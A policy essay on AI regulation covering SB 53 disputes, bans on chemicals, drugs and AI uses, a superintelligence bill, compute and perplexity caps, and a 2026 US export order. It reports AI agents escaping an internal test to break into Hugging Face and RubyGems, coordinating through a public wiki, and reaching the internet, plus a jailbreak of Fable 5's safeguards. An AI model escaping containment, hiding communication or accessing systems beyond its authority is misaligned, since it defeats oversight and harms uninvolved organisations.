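SB 53 makes it easier to reinterpret a framework than to change one. If OpenAI had materially changed its framework, it would have had to publish the new version and a justification, but by calling its reading a clarification, it could leave the text unchanged. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but only statements about a company's risks and compliance. A company that honestly misreads its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it, and a court would have to decide what the framework means.

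A second dispute followed in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the same four dangers as the EU Code and to assign the model a risk tier for each danger. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

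OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessments under its framework and their results. This allegation looks stronger than the first because it depends less on how one reads an unclear sentence.

### What the Attorney General has done

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, and he has announced no separate action over it.

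California Attorney General Bonta has acted on the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

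The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Much like SB 53, the complaint would hold a company to what it wrote about its own practices.

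SB 53's own reporting duty did not cover the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can be serious without meeting any of these conditions.

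In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to get past a third party's security. SB 53 already required the company's framework to address internal use, so that requirement covered the new kind of model, but the law's fixed definition of an incident did not include what the model did.

Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, but some have sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead. In November, four nonprofits sought an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over their models' unauthorised actions (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

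### A standard the company can loosen

These laws handle rapid change well because the developer must assess a model's new abilities under the framework without waiting for the legislature. But the developer also decides how strict the framework is.

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test each model for four weeks before release. A rival moves faster, so the company changes "four weeks" to "a suitable period" on Monday and releases its model on Tuesday after three days of testing. It publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The company has probably complied fully with SB 53, which requires a justification but sets no standard for its quality.

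That is still an improvement on a purely voluntary policy, because the company has to announce the change. When OpenAI stopped promising to test fine-tuned versions of most models in 2025, an outsider had to find the omission by comparing documents. SB 53 would now require the company to publish a justification if such a change was material. But legal force also gives companies a good reason to write vague promises, since they can be fined for breaking precise ones. New York's demand for detail may limit this, depending on how firmly its new office enforces it.

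*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to learn. AI companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which can inform later laws. This is a good reason to begin with a management rule when nobody knows what a sound technical standard would look like.

SB 53, however, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It requires them to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require any particular assessment. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, which are exempt from public records requests, but the law gives it no power to test models. Ziosi accepts that California will need stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Until then, much of the checking falls to groups such as the Midas Project, which can compare only what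 a company has published.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

The federal government has not displaced state AI laws so far. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could displace the state laws, but Barmann reports that in mid-November 2026 it was still considering a comprehensive AI bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Illinois has joined California and New York with a frontier law of its own (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

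SB 53 does not apply, by its own terms, where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the law's requirements without California amending it. For incident reports, state offices in California and New York may let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The offices must withdraw that permission if the federal rule no longer meets this condition.

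## Prohibitions

A ban leaves a company much less to decide than a duty to write its own safety framework. If the conduct is illegal, nobody has to judge whether the company's plan for it was good enough. But lawmakers still have to describe what they are banning, and how well the ban ages depends largely on the kind of description they choose:

- A ban on a *listed item* names the thing itself, such as a particular drug. It is easy to apply but also easy to avoid, because a small change can produce something that is not on the list.
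- A ban on a *use* names what people may not do, whichever tool they do it with. A better tool does not get around it, but a new use might.
- A ban on an *effect* covers anything that produces a given result, including inventions its drafters never imagined. Someone has to prove the effect in each case.
- A ban on a *capability* covers a system for what it could do, before anyone has done it. It needs a test that can find the capability.

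### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general ban with lists of chemicals. The ban covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but illegal in an artillery shell. The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must routinely declare and which sites international inspectors visit. Schedule 1 has the tightest limits.

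In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter by smearing a Novichok on a door handle. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list any of them, although a Russian chemist had revealed the programme in 1992, before states signed the treaty. The attack still broke the treaty's general ban, which covers any toxic chemical used for a purpose the treaty does not permit. The gap was in verification, because a laboratory could hold a Novichok without the declarations and limits that apply to listed nerve agents.

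In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the treaty's enforcement body identified a nerve agent that closely resembled the new entries but was not among them. The list was out of date again within three months, but the general ban covered both attacks without amendment.

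A ban based on purpose leaves room to argue about which uses it allows. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to the opioid fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and states disagreed for years about whether these drugs were among them. A majority of those voting decided only in 2021 that using such drugs as aerosols is not legitimate law enforcement.

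### Drug laws

Drug laws traditionally listed banned substances by name, and chemists evaded these laws by changing a molecule slightly. In the early 1980s, American makers of "designer drugs" altered fentanyl and sold each new version until officials listed it. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which covers substances intended for human consumption that are "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs in their chemical structure and in their real or claimed effects.

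This rule can apply to a drug that nobody has made yet, but chemists have no agreed measure of similarity. In 1992, chemists disagreed in a Colorado court about whether a drug called AET was similar enough to a listed one, and the judge ruled that the law was too vague to apply to AET. Other courts have mostly upheld the Act, but a seller may not know whether a product is illegal until a jury decides.

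Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which applies regardless of a drug's chemical structure. Parliament passed it because shops were openly selling "legal highs" and new drugs kept appearing, with European authorities recording 101 for the first time in 2014 alone. The Act bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with exemptions that include alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, food and medicines.

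The Home Office, the ministry responsible, published its review of the Act in November 2018. It found that open sale had largely ended and that more than 300 shops had stopped selling the drugs. The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had taken one in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, but it was already falling before the Act, so the Act can't account for the whole drop. The ban worked best on sellers the police could easily find. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabis remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

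The ban's breadth also made it vague. The government's drug advisers had warned in 2015 that nobody could conclusively prove a substance psychoactive without giving it to people, so prosecutors have relied on laboratory tests of how a drug acts on cells. In 2016 ministers accepted that "poppers", which widen the blood vessels, fell outside the ban because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later, in a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count. The ruling made the legality of poppers doubtful again, though neither the drug nor the statute had changed.

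The old list of controlled drugs was still needed after the 2016 Act's blanket ban. Two nitrous oxide trials collapsed in 2017 after judges accepted that the gas was an exempt medicine, although the Court of Appeal then rejected that defence for recreational sales. The Act also leaves possession mostly legal, so in 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the list, largely to let police act against people who simply had the drug.

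### The EU's banned uses

Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibit specific uses of AI. A city council that denies housing to residents with low social scores breaks the law whether it uses a simple statistical program or the most capable model available.

A new kind of model can still fall outside a ban's wording. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. That limit made sense when emotion recognition mostly relied on cameras. A language model can now read a year of someone's work messages and estimate whether they are angry or about to resign. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat inferences from the content of written text as outside the ban, although the harm to the worker's privacy is much the same.

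Another ban covers predicting that someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A general model can process a person's whole file, so police will nearly always be able to point to other information the model used.

New harms are a bigger problem, because a ban on uses covers only the uses on the list. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. Users did this to photographs of thousands of women and some children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

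When the Commission later reviewed the bans, it found a gap. The original entries mostly protect people whom an AI system watches, judges or influences, and the drafters did not include someone who had never used the system but whose photograph a stranger had uploaded.

They could have done so without predicting any new technology. An app called DeepNude had produced fake nude pictures of women in June 2019, nearly two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Grok made the abuse free, public and very easy, but the harm was already well known.

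The new bans were part of the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* dates the original proposal to 19 November 2025, about five weeks before the scandal, and Parliament and Council added the bans during negotiations. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans have applied since 2 December, just over eleven months after the images began to spread. That is fast for EU legislation, but it depended on a suitable bill already being under negotiation. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to start a new law.

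Other laws worked faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks, and X announced restrictions on such edits in mid-January. The Commission opened an investigation that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from their services, whatever technology causes them. Producing sexual images of children was already a crime throughout the EU. Victims therefore had some protection despite the missing entry in Article 5, but its absence meant that AI law could not be used against a company just for supplying the tool.

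AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, describes two new entries, one for intimate images made without the person's explicit consent and one for child sexual abuse material. The law firm Cooley explains that they treat makers and users differently. A company or person who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to generate such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, but also in a second case, where all of the following are true:

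1. Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works.
2. Producing them takes no significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that it sees or that people report.

This second case should age much better than a ban on "nudifier apps" would have. A company can't avoid it by advertising its product as a general image editor, and the standard for an adequate safeguard can rise as safeguards improve. It also applies to systems already on the market, unlike many of the Act's other duties.

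It has limits, however. Someone who downloads an open-weight image model and retrains it to remove its safeguards has probably made a significant modification, so the original developer may not be responsible. The ban on adult images covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it is unclear whether it includes pictures of women in bikinis, which were a large part of what Grok produced. The prohibition also does not cover a realistic fake video of a teacher confessing to theft. If such videos became common, existing labelling or defamation rules might deal with them, but an outright ban on the tools that make them would need another entry.

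### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Congress has not passed it. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system meets the first definition if it outperforms people at thinking in most domains or tasks, and the second if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

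The first definition changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains. A model as good as a professional at law, programming and translation might have met that definition. The later version requires more but still does not specify who decides what counts as a domain. A model can be better than any mathematician at proofs and worse than a child at folding a towel, so whether it meets the definition depends on which tasks someone counts.

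The bill would also immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, individuals would face penalties of up to 20 years in prison and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

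The bill's most demanding part concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill counts internal use as deployment, so it would avoid the EU's dispute about models that never leave the developer.

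In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that this part of the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who stated in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait the bill lists. People could debate whether AI accelerates research "greatly", but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

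Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to most regulation, but judging by the text, its objection looks right. Supporters might reply that they want to catch current models because they want to stop development, but that reply fits the pause better than the precursor ban. If the precursor ban already makes the leading models illegal, it is hard to see which advanced systems the new department could charter. Companies might remove the dangerous traits first, and the sponsors do want the department to supervise their removal, but nobody knows how to remove a language model's capacity to deceive and leave it able to write a novel or play poker.

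Like the Sanders and Casar bill, the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general clause with a list. The convention's list mostly determines where inspectors look, whereas under the bill, having a listed trait would itself be the offence. The convention's general ban depends on what the holder intends, so it can permit chlorine for water treatment. The bill's precursor clause depends on what a system can do, and a model could use the same skill to break into a hospital's network or to help the hospital's staff find and repair the weakness.

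Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that leaving safety to companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some people who want stronger AI regulation have still declined to support the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and can imagine a pause of several years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and limited to one country. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Asked how the skinny bill would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

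### Limiting capability by perplexity

A ban on capability needs a way to measure capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its loss is

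L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a floor on this number.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross the next limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November by calling for labs to agree on such limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people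 AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits would be voluntary.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure because it reflects gains in efficiency. If a developer finds a way to get the same model from a third of the compute, a compute cap misses the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. The employee was less sure that it was the right measure for pacing. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several.

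Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

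A company could get around the limit by stopping pre-training slightly early and teaching the model the rest later, when nobody checks its loss. It would comply with the limit and still build much the same model. The limit would then fail quietly, because capabilities would keep rising while every company complied.

Ivanov tried to estimate the size of that leak in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured how fast scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, and compared this with how fast the best open-weight models improved overall. The first rate was 52% of the second (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best open-weight models gained ten points a year on the index, models whose base models stayed at the same perplexity would gain about five.

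A cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading companies' models. Ivanov thinks it may not, especially under a cap, because companies that could not improve pre-training would put their money and best researchers into the other methods. Those methods might well then contribute more to progress than they did in his data. Halving the speed could still help a regulator that needs time to write rules, but a fixed perplexity limit would not stop capability from rising.

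### Treaties that cap training compute

Some researchers want governments to cap training compute by international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, written partly by members of the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Countries would track advanced chips from factory to data centre, license their use and, eventually, build limits into the hardware to prevent very large training runs. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

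To limit capability, a cap on training compute has to fall over time. The compute needed for a given capability has been dropping about threefold a year, and at that rate a cap would need to be about 80 times lower after four years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that new methods would soon make any fixed figure outdated. It suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given level on broad capability tests with less compute than before. Because the tests are imprecise, the panel would include a large safety margin.

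That procedure is sensible, but it gives a developer that finds a more efficient method a reason to hide it, because publishing the method would lower the cap for everyone, including that developer. A falling cap also covers more people over time. At first it would affect a few companies that can afford lawyers and whose enormous data centres are hard to hide. After several years it would affect universities and small firms, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. A government that supported the original cap might not support one that reaches this far.

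The alternative is to slow the efficiency gains. The institute's draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. In theory, this would let the cap stay at the same level for longer. But ideas are much harder to detect than data centres, and a ban on publishing research would meet strong resistance in many countries.

A fixed cap can still delay dangerous systems. Developers would have to find new methods before they could build a more capable model, and safety research could progress in the meantime. But governments would need to say openly that the cap was meant only to delay. If they described it as a permanent ban on dangerous AI, the treaty could remain in force and everyone could obey it while models below the cap became as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

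### The case for a bright line

The best argument for banning superintelligence is that lawmakers would not have to predict which harm comes first. California's SB 53 lists categories of incident, and within a year of its signing, OpenAI's models carried out a break-in that fell outside them. The EU's code of practice names four dangers, so developers may comply fully and still cause a fifth. A ban on building superintelligence would cover harms that nobody had listed, because the system that could cause them would not exist.

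In *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), published in Time magazine, the campaigner Andrea Miotti argues for a ban and cites the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that countries can act together against a shared threat. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a similar call, backed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Because this ban is conditional, it would not require anyone to know today what a safe superintelligence would look like.

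The ozone example supports regular revision as much as bright lines. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began as a list of eight chemicals, and governments have since extended it to nearly a hundred. One group of replacements, the HFCs, spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members added them in 2016. The treaty succeeded because people kept measuring the ozone layer and the gases, and changed the list when they needed to.

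Supporters also argue that a breach of a bright line is easy to see. Bans on human reproductive cloning have this advantage because a cloned baby would be hard to deny, and there is no confirmed case of one. An engineer who saw a company begin a forbidden training run would know it was illegal without reading the company's safety framework, and so would a judge. OpenAI could argue that its framework was "ambiguous" about the safeguards its coding model needed, but a company would find it much harder to dispute that a training run ten times over a legal limit broke the law.

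A prohibition works only if the line is as clear as its supporters assume. Cloning also had few customers, whereas some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. A cap on compute is fairly easy to monitor because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, but compute is a poor measure of capability. A ban on "superintelligence" targets capability directly, but a developer could honestly believe that its model was below the threshold and might discover otherwise only after using it. According to the sponsors' announcement of the bill, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than a thousand of its agents had found a way onto the internet.

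## How existing rules responded to the models of 2026

In 2026, several regimes faced the same handful of AI models within a few months. The US government used a 2018 export law, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act, California had SB 53, and the developers had their own safety policies. Because the models were the same, the differences in response come mostly from the rules and the people applying them.

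### The models and the incidents

- In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model for defence.
- On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.
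- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's models had got out of an internal test of their hacking ability.
- On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Meta disclosed an incident of its own later.
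- In September, two earlier cases came out. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, dates both.

The RubyGems attack therefore stayed out of public view for about four months.

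### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The department's letter did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

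Americans lost access too, although the order did not mention them. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available. Checking nationality would have been hard even with more time, because many people reach a model through other software. For example, an American firm's coding tool might send requests automatically on behalf of a contractor in Poland without either the firm or Anthropic noticing.

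The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

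Anthropic later published test results to support its side. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so officials and rivals could repeat the work.

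There were also reasons to suspect that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But the German broadcaster DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that they were worried about more than one company.

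That request may be the more troubling precedent because it leaves very little that anyone can publish or challenge in court, whereas a formal order at least leaves a letter.

### Is using a model an "export"?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which confidentially imposes a licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg published this letter on 16 June, and a later Harvard Law Review essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, identifies the two provisions Commerce cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia.

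The first objection is that the order was much wider than the second provision. That provision concerns military intelligence in a list of countries, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilians such as a Danish accountant. The letter also did not state which military uses the models served.

The second objection concerns the word "export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Suppose a German engineer in Boston, on a temporary visa, asks Fable 5 to check some code. She gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside the controls, and the department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not release a technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill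 to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

Commerce had two possible arguments. The first was that foreign developers could use their access to distil the model, which might amount to a slow release. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this weak, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version they buy, and the rules on release to foreigners still exempt that version. The second, which Rozenshtein suggests, was that some of the model's outputs might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. This fits the danger officials described better. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, so Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous outputs from the rest.

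A control on the weights would have had a stronger legal basis but achieved almost nothing, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the authority "facially plausible". The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, calls it "novel and uncertain". Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the urgency. The next company to receive such a letter will probably face the same unresolved question about the authority behind it.

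### What ended the order

Anthropic and the government spent the rest of June in talks. The company trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

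On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic gave four undertakings:

1. Government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and can test both before a broad release.
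2. The company will tell the government quickly about significant ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
3. It will set up teams for joint security research and contribute computing power to government testing.
4. It will work towards a shared but voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began drafting a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring the severity of *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would have scored near the bottom on the first criterion. The company admitted that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act",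 which was consistent with its own recent experience.

The undertakings apply only to Anthropic and are apparently no more than promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but other developers can't tell from this what they would have to show.

The June order shows how quickly the government can apply a broad standing power to a new technology. Because Congress had written "emerging technology" into the law in 2018, nobody had to define a Mythos-class model or count its training compute before acting in 2026. But a power to require licences is poorly suited to fixing a safeguard. The department could not order a better classifier, so it cut off access and bargained. Meanwhile, people using Mythos 5 to protect their own networks also lost access. Anthropic, which had itself called for a power to block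 unsafe models, objected to the lack of a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

The same statute was of little use in July because the danger came from an American company's models inside its own laboratory, and nobody was exporting anything. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded within days by introducing an "AI Kill Switch Act" in Congress, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

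### Enforcement in the EU since August

The European Commission had limited power over Mythos in the spring because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model anyway. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that once the Commission's enforcement powers began, it would make sure it got any access it needed.

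Those powers took effect on 2 August, and they allow much smaller steps than an American export order. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to it. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider can face a fine for breaking the rules or for giving a misleading answer. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also be fined just for refusing to answer.

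The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their heavier duties. The Commission also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

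It is less clear how the formal requests affected the companies in the news. Cornelißen cites a report that they went mainly to firms that were not already talking informally to the AI Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. It makes some sense for the AI Office to use formal powers on the companies it knows least about, but a company cannot be fined for a bad answer in an informal conversation.

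By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped it get access, though OpenAI had already been willing to share a model without them. The next day Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded reporters that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

### Who told Brussels, and when

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But senior Commission officials had told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

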